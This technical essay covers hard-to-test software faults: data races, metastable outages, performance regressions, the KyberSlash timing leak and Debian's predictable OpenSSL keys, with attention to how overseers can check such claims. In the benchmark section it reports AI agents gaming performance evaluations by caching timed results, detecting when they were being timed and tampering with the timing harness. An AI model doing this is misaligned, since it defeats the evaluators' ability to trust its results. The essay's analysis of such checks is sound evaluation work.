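Many programmers who got a race report for a working program would ask for a run in which it fails, and some good examples support them. Oracle's guide to its own race detector describes several threads running through a loop, where any thread may set a flag from zero to one to tell the others to stop. A thread that reads the flag too late does some unnecessary work, but according to the guide, the race does not make the result incorrect. Even the optimisation that ruined the earlier example would be harmless here, because the loop ends without the flag.

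The rules also differ between languages. A Java string computes its hash code, a number used to look it up in tables, on the first request and then stores it. Two threads may do this at the same time without a lock. Manson (2008) says in *Benign Data Races in Java* that this works. The main reason is that a string never changes, so both threads store the same number. Unlike C++, Java gives programs with data races some guarantees, although Adve and Boehm consider its attempt to do so only a limited success.

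In C and C++, the argument that a race is harmless often depends on what its author can imagine. Take a counter that only needs to be roughly right. It seems that the worst a race can do is lose a few counts, but Adve and Boehm mention real code that lost about half. The total can also come out too high. Suppose the machine stores the counter as two groups of three digits, and two threads each add one to 999:

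1. Thread 1 computes 1,000 and writes the upper group, so memory now holds 1,999.
2. Thread 2 adds one to that and writes 2,000.
3. Thread 1 writes its lower group, 000, which leaves the total at 2,000.

The right answer was 1,001. Oracle's flag relies on a different assumption, that threads can safely write the same value at the same time. Boehm (2012) warns in slides that even these redundant writes can fail, and refers readers to his paper *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races* (2011).

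Milewski (2014), who writes about C++, had earlier given examples of benign races from the Windows kernel. He says they worked because Microsoft compiled the kernel with a specific compiler for a specific processor, and that portable code must not have data races at all. He calls the usual defence, that nobody can see how the code could fail, "proof by lack of imagination". When a reader brought up Boehm's 2011 paper, Milewski replied that Boehm was writing about portable C++, while Microsoft's researchers were writing about code for their own compiler. So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who ships one compiled program for one processor can examine that program and may be right that it works, but this gives no assurance to someone who will compile the source again next year.

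Whether data races can be harmless is still disputed. Julian S. (2012), who worked on the race detector Helgrind and used it on large C++ programs, calls the idea of harmless races a "dangerous myth". Candea, Zamfir and Kasikci (2015) describe the question as still under vigorous scientific debate. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, cite earlier studies for the claim that most data races are benign and need no fix.

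For C and C++ code that people will keep compiling, the language-standard view seems better. An overseer needs only the rule and the detector to accept a race report, but accepting that the race is harmless requires an expert's argument about a particular compiler and processor, and requires it again after each upgrade. The other side is right that acting on reports takes work and carries risk. Declaring a flag atomic takes a minute, but Behrang and colleagues found that an average data race at Uber took 11 days from start to finish, and a hasty lock can slow a program down or introduce a new fault.

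### Language models as race finders and repairers

A critic that has only read the code can also claim a data race. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 language models detect races this way. Each model read 100 C programs of at most 400 lines, half of them with a data race, and judged whether each program had one without running it. The models recognised between 37% and 97% of the races. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared the top score, and Opus 4.7 almost never raised a false alarm.

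In one round of the test, the 14 models together missed 205 races. Bayer and colleagues had Opus 4.7, one of the 14, sort the mistakes. By its count, the models had noticed the problem in 72 of these cases and then dismissed it, often by arguing about what would happen in practice. The prompt had defined a data race, and the models only had to decide whether there was one. The models seem to have picked up the programmers' habit of excusing races, though the evidence for this depends on sorting done by one of the models tested.

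The same round produced 26 false alarms in about 700 verdicts on race-free programs. Half of the test programs had a race, but the share in ordinary code is surely much lower. If one program in 50 had a race, and models caught 71% of the racy programs and raised a false alarm on 3.7% of the rest, only about 28% of their race reports would be correct. For Opus 4.7 the figure would be about 80%, although its false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake in 200 verdicts. An overseer would do well to ask for a race detector's report as well as the model's verdict.

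Researchers who build on language models disagree about whether a race alone should count as a bug. In *CONCUR*, a benchmark by Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), 23 models write concurrent Java programs, and a model checker explores the possible schedules within set limits. A program with a data race fails regardless of its output. Li and colleagues' repair system, ConFixAgent, instead tries different schedules until a bug appears and only then asks a model for a fix.

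Uber's repair tool, Dr.Fix, gives a language model the race report and the relevant code, usually with an expert's fix for a similar race as an example. It then runs the affected package's tests 1,000 times to see whether the detector still finds the race. Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced fixes for 224 of 404 reproducible races, and Uber's developers accepted 193 of the fixes. They rejected the other 31, some because the fixes were too intricate, some because the developers preferred a broader rewrite, and some because the fixes were wrong even though they had passed the tests.

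## Faults of speed and load

By 2:25 a.m. on 20 October 2025, Amazon's engineers had restored the DNS record that a race condition had emptied, and DynamoDB was working again. Even with the original cause fixed, attempts to start new rental servers in the region kept failing for another three hours.

AWS traces this to the DropletWorkflow Manager, a program that holds a lease on every physical server in EC2, the company's server rental service. The lease is a time-limited record the manager uses to track the server. To keep the lease, the manager has to check the server's state every few minutes, and that check needs DynamoDB. During the outage the checks failed and the leases gradually lapsed. Customers' running servers were unaffected, but EC2 does not place anything new on a machine without a lease.

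When DynamoDB came back, the manager had so many leases to set up that its attempts timed out and more attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no recovery procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the manager handled any single request incorrectly. Timing out a slow attempt and trying again are both sensible. The fault was that the queue was too long for the timeout, so a test that sends one request and checks the answer would pass.

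### A queue that cannot recover

AWS did not publish the relevant numbers, so this example uses invented ones to show how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a manager looks after 9,000 servers, can complete 100 lease requests per second, and has to renew each lease every five minutes. That is 30 requests per second, less than a third of its capacity. Requests wait in a single queue. A request that is not complete after 30 seconds expires, and a replacement joins the back of the queue. The expired request keeps its place, and the manager spends as much time on it as on a live one.

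After a long outage all 9,000 leases have lapsed, so 9,000 requests arrive at once:

| Seconds after the outage ends | Leases in place | Expired requests in the queue | Live requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 90 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |

The manager sets up 3,000 leases in the first half minute. The other 6,000 requests then expire, and their replacements line up behind them. The manager takes a minute to work through the expired requests, and by then the replacements have expired too. It is now working at full speed but will never set up another lease. After five minutes the first 3,000 leases come up for renewal, and they lapse.

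With 5,000 servers, the same manager recovers in 80 seconds. It sets up 3,000 leases before the first timeout, spends 20 seconds on the 2,000 expired requests, and still has 10 seconds to complete some of the replacements before they expire. In this model, recovery fails once the number of servers reaches 6,000, twice the number of requests the manager can complete within one timeout.

Restarting the manager empties the queue, but this alone does not help if all 9,000 requests return immediately. If someone also admits only 3,000 requests every half minute, every server has a lease after 90 seconds. Changing the code to discard expired requests without processing them has the same effect.

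### Metastable failures

Engineers call this kind of failure metastable. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term to distributed systems research in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger overloads the system, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the model, the trigger is the outage and the sustaining effect is the work spent on expired requests. AWS's description of the lease manager fits this definition, though AWS does not use the term.

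(Another loop formed later that morning. Newly started servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks on them alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the health-checking system, and the delays led it to take working capacity out of service. Engineers broke the loop by turning off automatic failover. This is a less clear case of metastability, because the network delays that set it off had not yet ended.)

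*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example. A database can answer 300 requests per second. Its operators add a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can now handle 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Huang and colleagues use the term "vulnerable" for a system like this, which copes with its load until something temporarily overloads it.

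Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 cases that appeared to be metastable failures. Most of those with a reported duration lasted for hours, and the longest lasted three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers recovered from more than half by shedding load. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Many reports lack details, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they mark some cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports only about serious incidents, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often small systems get stuck in this way.

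Brooker (2021), who writes about distributed systems, considers the 2021 paper important but thinks it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such problems. It is harder for a critic of code to decide whether vulnerability is a defect at all. Huang and colleagues note that operators choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient. The owner of the database above might agree that a cache failure would bring the service down and still decide that a database ten times as large costs too much.

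### Testing whether a system recovers

A tester can check the model manager by connecting it to 9,000 simulated servers without leases, waiting ten minutes and counting the leases. This test fails every time, but the tester has to choose its conditions well. A test that starts with all leases in place will pass. A test with 900 servers, which takes nine seconds, will also pass unless the tester slows the manager down tenfold. And because "the system eventually recovers" is a liveness requirement, which sets no deadline, the tester has to choose a time limit, in this case ten minutes.

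AWS was already testing this system at scale before the outage. Afterwards it promised an additional test suite for lease recovery, so it evidently believes an executable check for this fault is feasible. It also promised to limit incoming work based on queue length in the system that distributes network settings, where a long backlog had built up after the leases were restored.

Tests of this size take a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the problem with fewer. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to work out when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. A critic could attach such a model to a critique for anyone to run, but the result is only as good as the model's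 assumptions. In the lease example, the result depends on the assumption that an expired request takes as much work as a live one, and someone who cannot read the manager's code has no way to check that.

### Slow code that gives the right answer

A performance fault can make a function slow without making its answer wrong. Suppose a function checks a list for duplicates by comparing every entry with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n entries. A list of 100 entries needs 4,950 comparisons, and the function finishes at once. A list of a million needs about 500 billion, which takes almost an hour and a half at 100 million comparisons per second.

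Some speed faults appear only when the input is both large and arranged in a particular way. A simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, splits a list around its first entry. It is fast on a shuffled list, but it needs about n²/2 comparisons to sort a list of n entries that is already in order. A test with a large random list would not reveal the problem.

Finding an input that exposes slow code can be hard even for someone who knows where the slow code is. For *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) collected changes that expert programmers had made to speed up widely used Python libraries. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each change and the relevant files, and asked it to write a program that would run faster after the change. In 47% of cases, the program did not run significantly faster. Newer models may well do better, but a critic looking for slow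 code does not have the expert's change to start from.

### How slow is too slow

A critic that has a suitable input must still choose a time limit for the test, and the programmer can dispute that choice. The result also depends on the machine, since code that fails on one computer may pass on a faster one.

Comparing two versions of the code on one machine avoids some of this. If the new version takes 40% longer than last week's to do the same job, most people will want an explanation. If the code has always been slow, a critic can write a faster version and show that it gives the same results on the existing tests. This proves that the code could be faster, but someone still has to decide whether the gain is worthwhile.

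### How many runs it takes to see a small slowdown

A program's running time varies slightly between runs on the same input, because other programs compete for the processor and the processor's speed changes. Suppose a new version is 3% slower and running times vary with a standard deviation of 5%. If a tester runs each version once, the slower version will look faster about one time in three.

More runs help, and a standard formula says how many the tester needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the running times and δ the slowdown, both as percentages of the normal running time. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown, the number of runs of each version is

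n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With σ = 5 and δ = 3, n is 43.6, so the tester needs about 44 runs per version. Detecting a 1% slowdown takes nine times as many, or about 390. Halving the noise σ cuts the runs needed to a quarter, so 11 would be enough to detect the 3% slowdown.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester runs the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, when the machine is busier, extra runs will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Alternating between the versions reduces this risk.

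He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, show how misleading a few runs can be. They ran the unit tests of popular Python projects three times before and three times after each of thousands of code changes, and kept the 1,696 changes that seemed to cut some test's running time by more than 30%. They then repeated the measurements with 20 runs and a statistical test, and required only a reliable gain of more than 5%. Just 140 changes passed. The conditions differed a little, since the later runs used five processor cores instead of one, but I suspect that much of the drop comes from the selection. Some projects have over 200,000 tests, and many of the largest apparent gains among so many will be due to chance.

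A critic that chooses its own evidence has the same opportunity. If it runs 40 benchmarks that a change did not affect, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect two false alarms on average, one of them an apparent slowdown. It can then cite that result in its critique without mentioning the other 39. The overseer's best defence is to repeat the measurement, because a false alarm rarely recurs in a second set of runs.

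### Counting operations instead of seconds

A tester can avoid most of the noise by counting operations. The duplicate check makes 4,950 comparisons on a list of 100 different entries, on any machine and at any time, so a test that allows at most 1,000 will always fail. This is close to a failing test in the strict sense, except that someone still has to justify the limit.

The limit is less arbitrary if it is based on how the number of comparisons grows with the list. The function makes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 entries and 1,999,000 for 2,000, which is four times as many. A method that first sorts the list would need only about 2.2 times as many. A check that fails if the count more than triples when the list doubles can therefore distinguish the two methods without anyone having to set an acceptable time in seconds. The check doesn't show that the slower method matters, since nobody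 will notice the difference if the list never has more than 20 entries.

Instruction counts can also mislead, because a program may execute fewer instructions and still take longer if it spends more time waiting for memory or for a lock. They are harder to use on large programs, too. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier benchmarks that got reliable measurements by simulating the hardware or reading the processor's built-in counters, but says that neither approach scales to the code it studies.

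### How AI benchmarks decide that code is faster

Researchers who test AI systems on performance work have to turn noisy timings into scores, so their rules are examples of workable checks. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency all start from a real change in which a human expert made code faster. The AI system gets the old code and has to speed it up without breaking its tests, and the expert's result is the threshold.

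GSO has 102 tasks, each graded pass or fail. To pass, the AI system's version must be correct and reach at least 95% of the expert's speed. The 5% margin presumably allows for noise. Each task includes several timed tests, and Shetty and colleagues combine the speedups with the harmonic mean, which gives a lot of weight to poor results. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the more common geometric mean gives a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean gives 0.2, a fivefold slowdown.

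In May 2025 no model passed 5% of the GSO tasks. GSO (2025) reported in a winter update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. The page doesn't include any models released since the summer of 2026, so the current best is probably higher. Some of these passes may not be real improvements. GSO now also publishes an adjusted score that penalises patches that cheat, for example by interfering with the timing program.

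SWE-Perf controls for noise the most carefully. It warms up the machine, runs each test 20 times and discards outliers. It then uses the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rank order of two sets of measurements, to check whether the new code is significantly faster. If it is, SWE-Perf shortens the old code's times by 1% and tests again, then by 2%, and so on until the difference is no longer significant. The AI system is credited only with the largest reduction at which the new code is still significantly faster. With the chosen false-alarm rate of 10%, 20 runs would detect a gain of about 3.4% four times in five if running times vary by 5%. The experts' changes scored an average of 10.85% by this measure, and the best AI system, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 2.26%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

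SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks. Ma and colleagues kept a task only if the expert's gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements, and they gave each test its own processor cores. When they repeated the whole measurement, scores changed by less than 0.5%. An AI system's score is its speedup as a fraction of the expert's, again combined across tasks with a harmonic mean. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 15 models, at 0.225.

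Of the model's patches, 43% passed the correctness tests and ran faster than the expert's, although that score sounds as if the model achieved less than a quarter of what experts can do. Much of the difference comes from the harmonic mean. A system that beats the expert by 20% on half the tasks and gets a tenth of the expert's speedup on the rest would score 0.18. So even with very stable measurements, how good an AI system appears at this work depends on the averaging method.

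A timing check also covers only the workload that someone chose to time. Ma and colleagues found patches that were fast only on inputs of the exact shape tested, and agents that saved results from one timed run to reuse in the next. Some agents tried to detect when they were being timed. Ma and colleagues added checks to their harness to reject the last two tricks. An overseer who accepts a faster version of some code as proof that the old one was slow would need similar protection, and would also need to time the new version on inputs the critic did not choose.

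## A division that leaks a secret key through timing

A program has a timing fault if an attacker can learn a secret from how long it takes to run, even if it is fast enough for every user. In December 2023, cryptographers reported such a fault in the official code for Kyber, an encryption scheme that the US standards institute NIST had chosen to withstand quantum computers. One line of the code divided a secret number by 3,329. The answer was always right, but on some processors the division took longer for some numbers, and attackers could use those differences to recover the secret key. The fault is called KyberSlash, after the slash that programmers write for division.

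### The line that divides

Kyber, which NIST has since standardised as ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a shared key over a network that others can read. One computer publishes a public key and keeps a secret key. The other picks a random 256-bit message, encrypts it with the public key and sends the result, called the ciphertext. The first computer recovers the message in a step called decapsulation, and both derive the shared key from it.

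Kyber's arithmetic wraps around at q = 3,329, so the number after 3,328 is 0. Encryption turns each bit of the message into a number, 0 for a 0 and 1,665 for a 1, and hides it behind some noise. After decryption a little of the noise remains, so the program has to decide whether each number, or coefficient, is nearer to 0 or to 1,665. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, reproduce the line that made this decision. With q written out, it reads:

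```
t = (((t << 1) + 3329/2) / 3329) & 1;
```

The line doubles the coefficient t, adds 1,664, divides by 3,329, drops the remainder and keeps the last bit of the result. Here are the two coefficients on either side of the dividing line:

- For 832, the numerator is 2 × 832 + 1,664 = 3,328. Dividing by 3,329 gives 0, so the bit is 0.
- For 833, the numerator is 2 × 833 + 1,664 = 3,330. Dividing by 3,329 gives 1, so the bit is 1.

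Both are right, since 832 is nearer to 0 and 833 is nearer to 1,665. A tester could try all 3,329 possible coefficients in a moment, and the line would pass every time.

Bernstein and colleagues found that on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobbyist computer, the division takes 20 clock cycles longer once the numerator reaches 3,329. Decoding 833 therefore takes 20 cycles, or about 22 billionths of a second, longer than decoding 832.

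To avoid timing leaks, the programmers wrote constant-time code, in which no secret may determine which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) calls the name a misnomer, because code that follows both rules can still vary in running time. The Kyber line has no branches or lookups. The programmers could also reasonably expect the compiler to replace a division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, as compilers often do.

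### From twenty cycles to a key

The attacker sends specially made ciphertexts to the computer that holds the secret key and measures how long each decapsulation takes. In the smallest version of Kyber, the secret key consists of 512 numbers between −3 and 3. Bernstein and colleagues describe a ciphertext that makes one decrypted coefficient equal to 208 − 72s, where s is one of these secret numbers. If s is 3, the coefficient is −8, which wraps around to 3,321 and makes the division slow. For any other s, the coefficient is between 64 and 424, and the division is fast. The other divisions take the same time whatever s is, so a slow decapsulation means s is 3. Similar ciphertexts distinguish the remaining values.

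Timings on a real computer are noisy, so the attack program repeats its measurements and averages them. From time to time it guesses the whole secret key, computes the corresponding public key, and checks whether this matches the real one. It found the key in all ten attempts on the Raspberry Pi 2, each taking between two and three and a half hours.

The maintainers had removed this division on 1 December 2023, but patched versions still divided by 3,329 when they compressed a ciphertext, as Ravi (2023) reported on 30 December in *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations*. He believed that people had thought this harmless because ciphertexts are public. But decapsulation re-encrypts the recovered message to check that the sender made the ciphertext honestly, and an attacker who sent a dishonest ciphertext must not learn the result of this re-encryption.

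These later divisions, KyberSlash2, allow a faster attack than the original one, KyberSlash1. The attacker makes a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages, depending on one secret number. The two messages lead to completely different second encryptions, so many divisions change at once, and the attacker can choose pairs of messages whose total times are far apart. Bernstein and colleagues attacked the middle version of Kyber on an STM32F407 Discovery board, which has a simple Arm Cortex-M4 processor. Using the board's own cycle counts, they recovered the key in all ten attempts, each of which took about four minutes and 6,144 ciphertexts. When a second board did the timing from outside, the attack took about 20 minutes and again succeeded in all ten attempts.

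### Why one run shows nothing

One decapsulation on the Cortex-M4 takes roughly 900,000 cycles, and no particular count is wrong by itself. The time must not depend on the secret, so a tester has to compare runs, as with the four-line program that printed a secret bit.

The tester also cannot require every run to take equally long. Kyber builds some of its public data by drawing random numbers and discarding those that are too large, so the number of draws varies. This changes the running time without revealing the secret key. A useful check therefore has to separate timing variation caused by the secret key from other variation.

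### Comparing two sets of timings

One way to do this is statistical. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2016), in *Dude, is my code constant time?*, introduced a small tool called dudect that runs the code on the actual processor and needs no model of how the hardware behaves. It measures many runs with two classes of secret input and calculates Welch's t statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

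Here m₁ and m₂ are the average running times of the two classes, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. According to the tool's documentation, a t value above 5 means a leak is very likely. In the documentation's example, a program checks passwords with an ordinary comparison function, and t is 1,271 after 370,000 measurements.

Small leaks, like small slowdowns, take many runs to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100 cycles, a 20-cycle difference gives a t of about 5 after 1,250 runs per class, but a one-cycle difference needs 500,000 runs per class to reach the same t. Adjonyo and colleagues aimed for roughly 100,000 runs per class when they used dudect on candidates for new signature standards. With the same noise, that many runs would give a t of only about 2.2 for a one-cycle leak.

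The choice of inputs matters at least as much. According to the KyberSlash website, honest ciphertexts produce numerators close to 1,664, 4,993 or 8,320. On the Raspberry Pi 2, division is fast for the first group and slow for the other two. A 0 bit produces a numerator near 1,664 if its leftover noise is positive and near 8,320 if it is negative, and the two cases should be about equally common under any key. A test that compared two keys on honest ciphertexts would therefore probably find no difference in average time, but an attacker who chose the ciphertexts could still recover either key.

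When dudect finds a leak, it does not locate the faulty line. It also measures only the total time, so, as the research group CROCS points out, it misses code whose path depends on the secret if the paths take equally long. Its great advantage is that it can catch unexpected leaks caused by the hardware.

### Following the secret through the program

Cryptographers have long used a tool called Valgrind to look for timing leaks without measuring time. Valgrind monitors a program as it runs and warns when the program uses memory that was never given a value. Cryptographers mark the secret key as such memory, so Valgrind tracks everything computed from the key and warns when any of it determines a branch or a memory address.

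The standard version of the tool does not check divisions, so it would have missed KyberSlash. Bernstein and colleagues added this check and ran it on the November 2023 version of Kyber. With the compiler set to produce small code, the patched tool flagged every KyberSlash division. A single run is enough because the tool tracks how secret data reaches a division and doesn't need to measure a change in timing.

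Bernstein and colleagues then applied it to 1,283 implementations in SUPERCOP, a large collection of cryptographic code, and to four added implementations of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. The run took 87 minutes on a machine with 128 cores and reported secret divisions only in New Hope. A wider run over the collection's key-exchange schemes produced 11,610 warnings, which pointed to 556 lines of code in 139 implementations. They did not examine all of these warnings, and they stress that a warning does not mean an attacker can exploit the line.

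Many warnings of this type are wrong. Adjonyo and colleagues checked a small sample of alerts from TIMECOP, which uses the same Valgrind method, and found that 67% were not real violations of the constant-time rules. A common cause is that the tool treats a whole key file as secret when some of its data is public. A slower tool, BINSEC/REL2, analyzes pairs of runs and produces a concrete example of each violation. All of its alerts in the sample were real, though it found fewer problems overall.

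Like a race detector, Valgrind misses faults in code that does not run. It also examines only the compiled program it is given.

### Forbidding the division

Programmers can also rule out divisions of secret numbers before the program runs. F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, can label each number as secret or public. Its cryptography library has no division for secret integers, so a program that tries to divide one does not pass the type checker. Tamvada, Bhargavan and Kiefer first came across KyberSlash this way while writing a formally verified version of Kyber, when a division in their own code blocked the proof.

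The proof depends on the labels being correct. The same team, experts who were looking for this kind of fault, had missed half of it by marking ciphertexts as public. That label is correct when a sender encrypts a message but not during the second encryption in decapsulation. The type checker accepted the divisions in that step until Ravi's report led the team to correct the label.

The proof also covers only the source code. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries in thousands of ways and looked for leaks that the compiler had added. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch that was not in the source. Some of these programs came from HACL\*, a library whose source code had been formally verified. Schneider and colleagues did not look at divisions, so their figures leave out faults like KyberSlash.

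### The same line under another compiler or on another chip

Whether the Kyber line leaks depends first on the compiler. On Intel and AMD processors, the GCC compiler turns the division into a multiplication when it optimises for speed, but keeps the division when it optimises for size. On RISC-V processors, it keeps the division either way. Makers of small devices often optimise for size because memory is scarce, so a developer who tests the library on a laptop may be running different instructions from those on customers' devices.

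The chip matters too. For ciphertexts that an attacker chooses, the numerator can be any even number from 1,664 to 8,320. The measurements by Bernstein and colleagues and those on the KyberSlash website show how the division time changes over this range:

| Processor | Change in division time as the numerator rises | Extra time for 833 over 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2, division in software) | 20 cycles slower at 3,329, 2 more at 4,096, 1 more at 8,192 | 20 cycles |
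| Arm Cortex-A72 | 2 cycles slower at 3,329 | 2 cycles |
| Arm Cortex-M4 | 2 cycles slower at 2,048 | none |
| Arm Cortex-A55 | 1 cycle slower at 8,192 | none |
| AMD Zen 2 | 1 cycle slower at 8,192 | none |
| SiFive U74 (RISC-V) | 62 cycles faster at 2,048, 1 slower at 4,096, 1 more at 8,192 | none |

On the Cortex-M4, the division time jumps between coefficients 191 and 192, which both stand for a 0 bit. A tester who compared coefficients 832 and 833 on that chip would find no timing difference and might conclude that the code was safe.

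The repair has the same weakness. The official code now multiplies by 80,635 and drops the last 28 bits of the result, which works because 80,635 is very close to 2²⁸/3,329. But multiplication also takes variable time on some processors, and the C language allows a compiler to turn the new code back into a division. When Peter Schwabe, who maintains the official code, announced the fix, he acknowledged that "systematic guarantees cannot be obtained" from C code and an ordinary optimising compiler.

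A second leak in the same code soon proved him right. PQShield, a company that sells post-quantum software, found that several versions of the compiler Clang had turned a part of Kyber written to avoid branches into a branch on a secret bit. The company says its demonstration recovered a key in under ten minutes on a laptop. The maintainers fixed this by moving a few operations into a separate file, where Clang could no longer determine that the bit had only two possible values. Such arrangements are fragile. When Schneider and colleagues took code that had compiled safely and moved part of it into its own function, compilers began to add leaks.

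So a timing test that passes applies to one compiled program on one type of chip, with the inputs that the tester chose.

### What a critic could have submitted

On 15 December 2023, Bernstein (2023) wrote to a public mailing list, in *variable-time Kyber ref software*, that line 190 of one file divided a secret number. He expected "measurable, possibly exploitable" differences in timing but attached no test. Schwabe replied within 15 minutes that others had already reported the problem privately and that he had fixed it.

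Later that day, Schwabe asked whether Bernstein had checked that the division time varied on any processor. An hour and a half later, Bernstein posted a short script that times the division for every numerator from 1,664 to 8,320. On an AMD Zen 2 machine, he saw what looked like one extra cycle for numerators of 8,192 and above.

Someone who cannot read code could run that script and look for the jump. They would need a suitable chip and would have to trust that the script times what it is supposed to time. But the script shows only that the time taken to divide by 3,329 can vary. It contains no part of Kyber, so it does not show that a secret ever reaches the division.

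A non-specialist can also check whether a compiled program contains division instructions. Rod Chapman, who had written his own version of Kyber from scratch, did this by searching the compiler's output for "div". On an Arm machine, he found 12 divisions when he optimised for size and none at the other settings he tried. RustSec's *Timing side-channel in ML-DSA decomposition* (2025) reports a similar fault in a digital signature library, which an automatic scan for division instructions helped uncover. But programs also divide public numbers, which is harmless, so finding a division doesn't settle whether the critic is right.

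The link from the secret key to the division is the hardest part to check. A critic could attach a report from the patched Valgrind, though that tool did not exist when Bernstein wrote. The overseer would then have to trust the critic about which data are secret, which the team that found KyberSlash1 got wrong for KyberSlash2.

A working attack avoids this difficulty. The overseer can create a secret key on their own board, let the critic's program send ciphertexts from a second board and time the replies, and check whether the program returns the key. Nobody could guess such a key, so recovering it proves the leak even to someone who knows nothing about Kyber or division. The program has to run on a separate board because it might otherwise read the key from memory.

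Such a demonstration takes skill and time, and a failed attempt proves little. Bernstein published the first one on 30 December, fifteen days after his message. It had succeeded in only two of three attempts, and the slower success took more than six and a half hours. The maintainers had removed the division 29 days earlier, based on a report about what the code might do.

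## Debian's predictable keys and other faults of randomness

On 13 May 2008, the Linux distribution Debian announced that its systems had been making predictable keys for almost twenty months. An attacker could look these keys up, whereas the secret keys that KyberSlash leaked were not predictable and took thousands of measurements to recover. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, told users to replace every key made with the faulty software. These included keys for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server, and for the certificates that identify secure websites.

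Each of these keys was well formed and worked, so a test that checked a key's length and used it to encrypt and decrypt a message would have passed. The defect was that only about 32,768 different keys could occur for a given machine type, key type and key size.

### Two identical lines

The keys came from the random number generator in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. Such a generator always produces the same output from the same inputs, so its inputs must be unpredictable. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) describes the two relevant functions. `RAND_add` mixes a block of bytes into the generator's internal state, called the entropy pool. `RAND_bytes` writes random bytes into a block of memory that the calling program supplies.

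Both functions contained this line, which mixes the contents of the block `buf` into the pool:

```
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

In `RAND_add`, this is how the operating system's randomness gets into the pool. In `RAND_bytes`, the block is about to be overwritten and often holds only data left over from earlier use of the memory. The OpenSSL programmers mixed that data in too, because it could do no harm and might add a little unpredictability.

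The leftover data triggered so many warnings from Valgrind, the tool that cryptographers later adapted to find divisions involving secret data, that people checking programs built with OpenSSL struggled to find their own mistakes. In April 2006, a user reported the problem in Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006) and asked for a fix. The Debian maintainer traced the warnings to the two copies of the line and considered removing both.

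The Debian maintainer asked about removing the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, and wrote that he had no idea what effect this would have on the random number generator. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reprints the exchange. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging, and another contributor agreed. Cox thinks the developers probably never checked which lines the maintainer meant. Debian removed the line from both `RAND_bytes` and `RAND_add`. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that the first removal does almost no harm, but the second stops practically all randomness from entering the pool.

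The output still varied a little, because `RAND_bytes` also mixes in the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. This prevents a program that splits into two copies from producing the same "random" numbers in both. Linux process numbers at the time normally stopped at 32,768, which is why there were so few keys. Cox argues that this variation hid the fault, because if every key had been the same, somebody would probably have noticed long before the faulty version reached a stable release.

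The mistake was also easy to miss when reading the change. Hudson (2008), who had handled vulnerability reports for a security company's software, writes in *The actual change* that he did not see the problem the first time he read the patch, even though he read it after the announcement and knew it contained a serious fault.

### How many keys it takes to see a repeat

Suppose that a tester generates n keys, and that each key is equally likely to be any of the N = 32,768 possible ones. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of keys in the sample, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about

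1 − e^(−n(n−1)/(2N)).

| Keys generated | Pairs to compare | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 227 | 25,651 | 54% |
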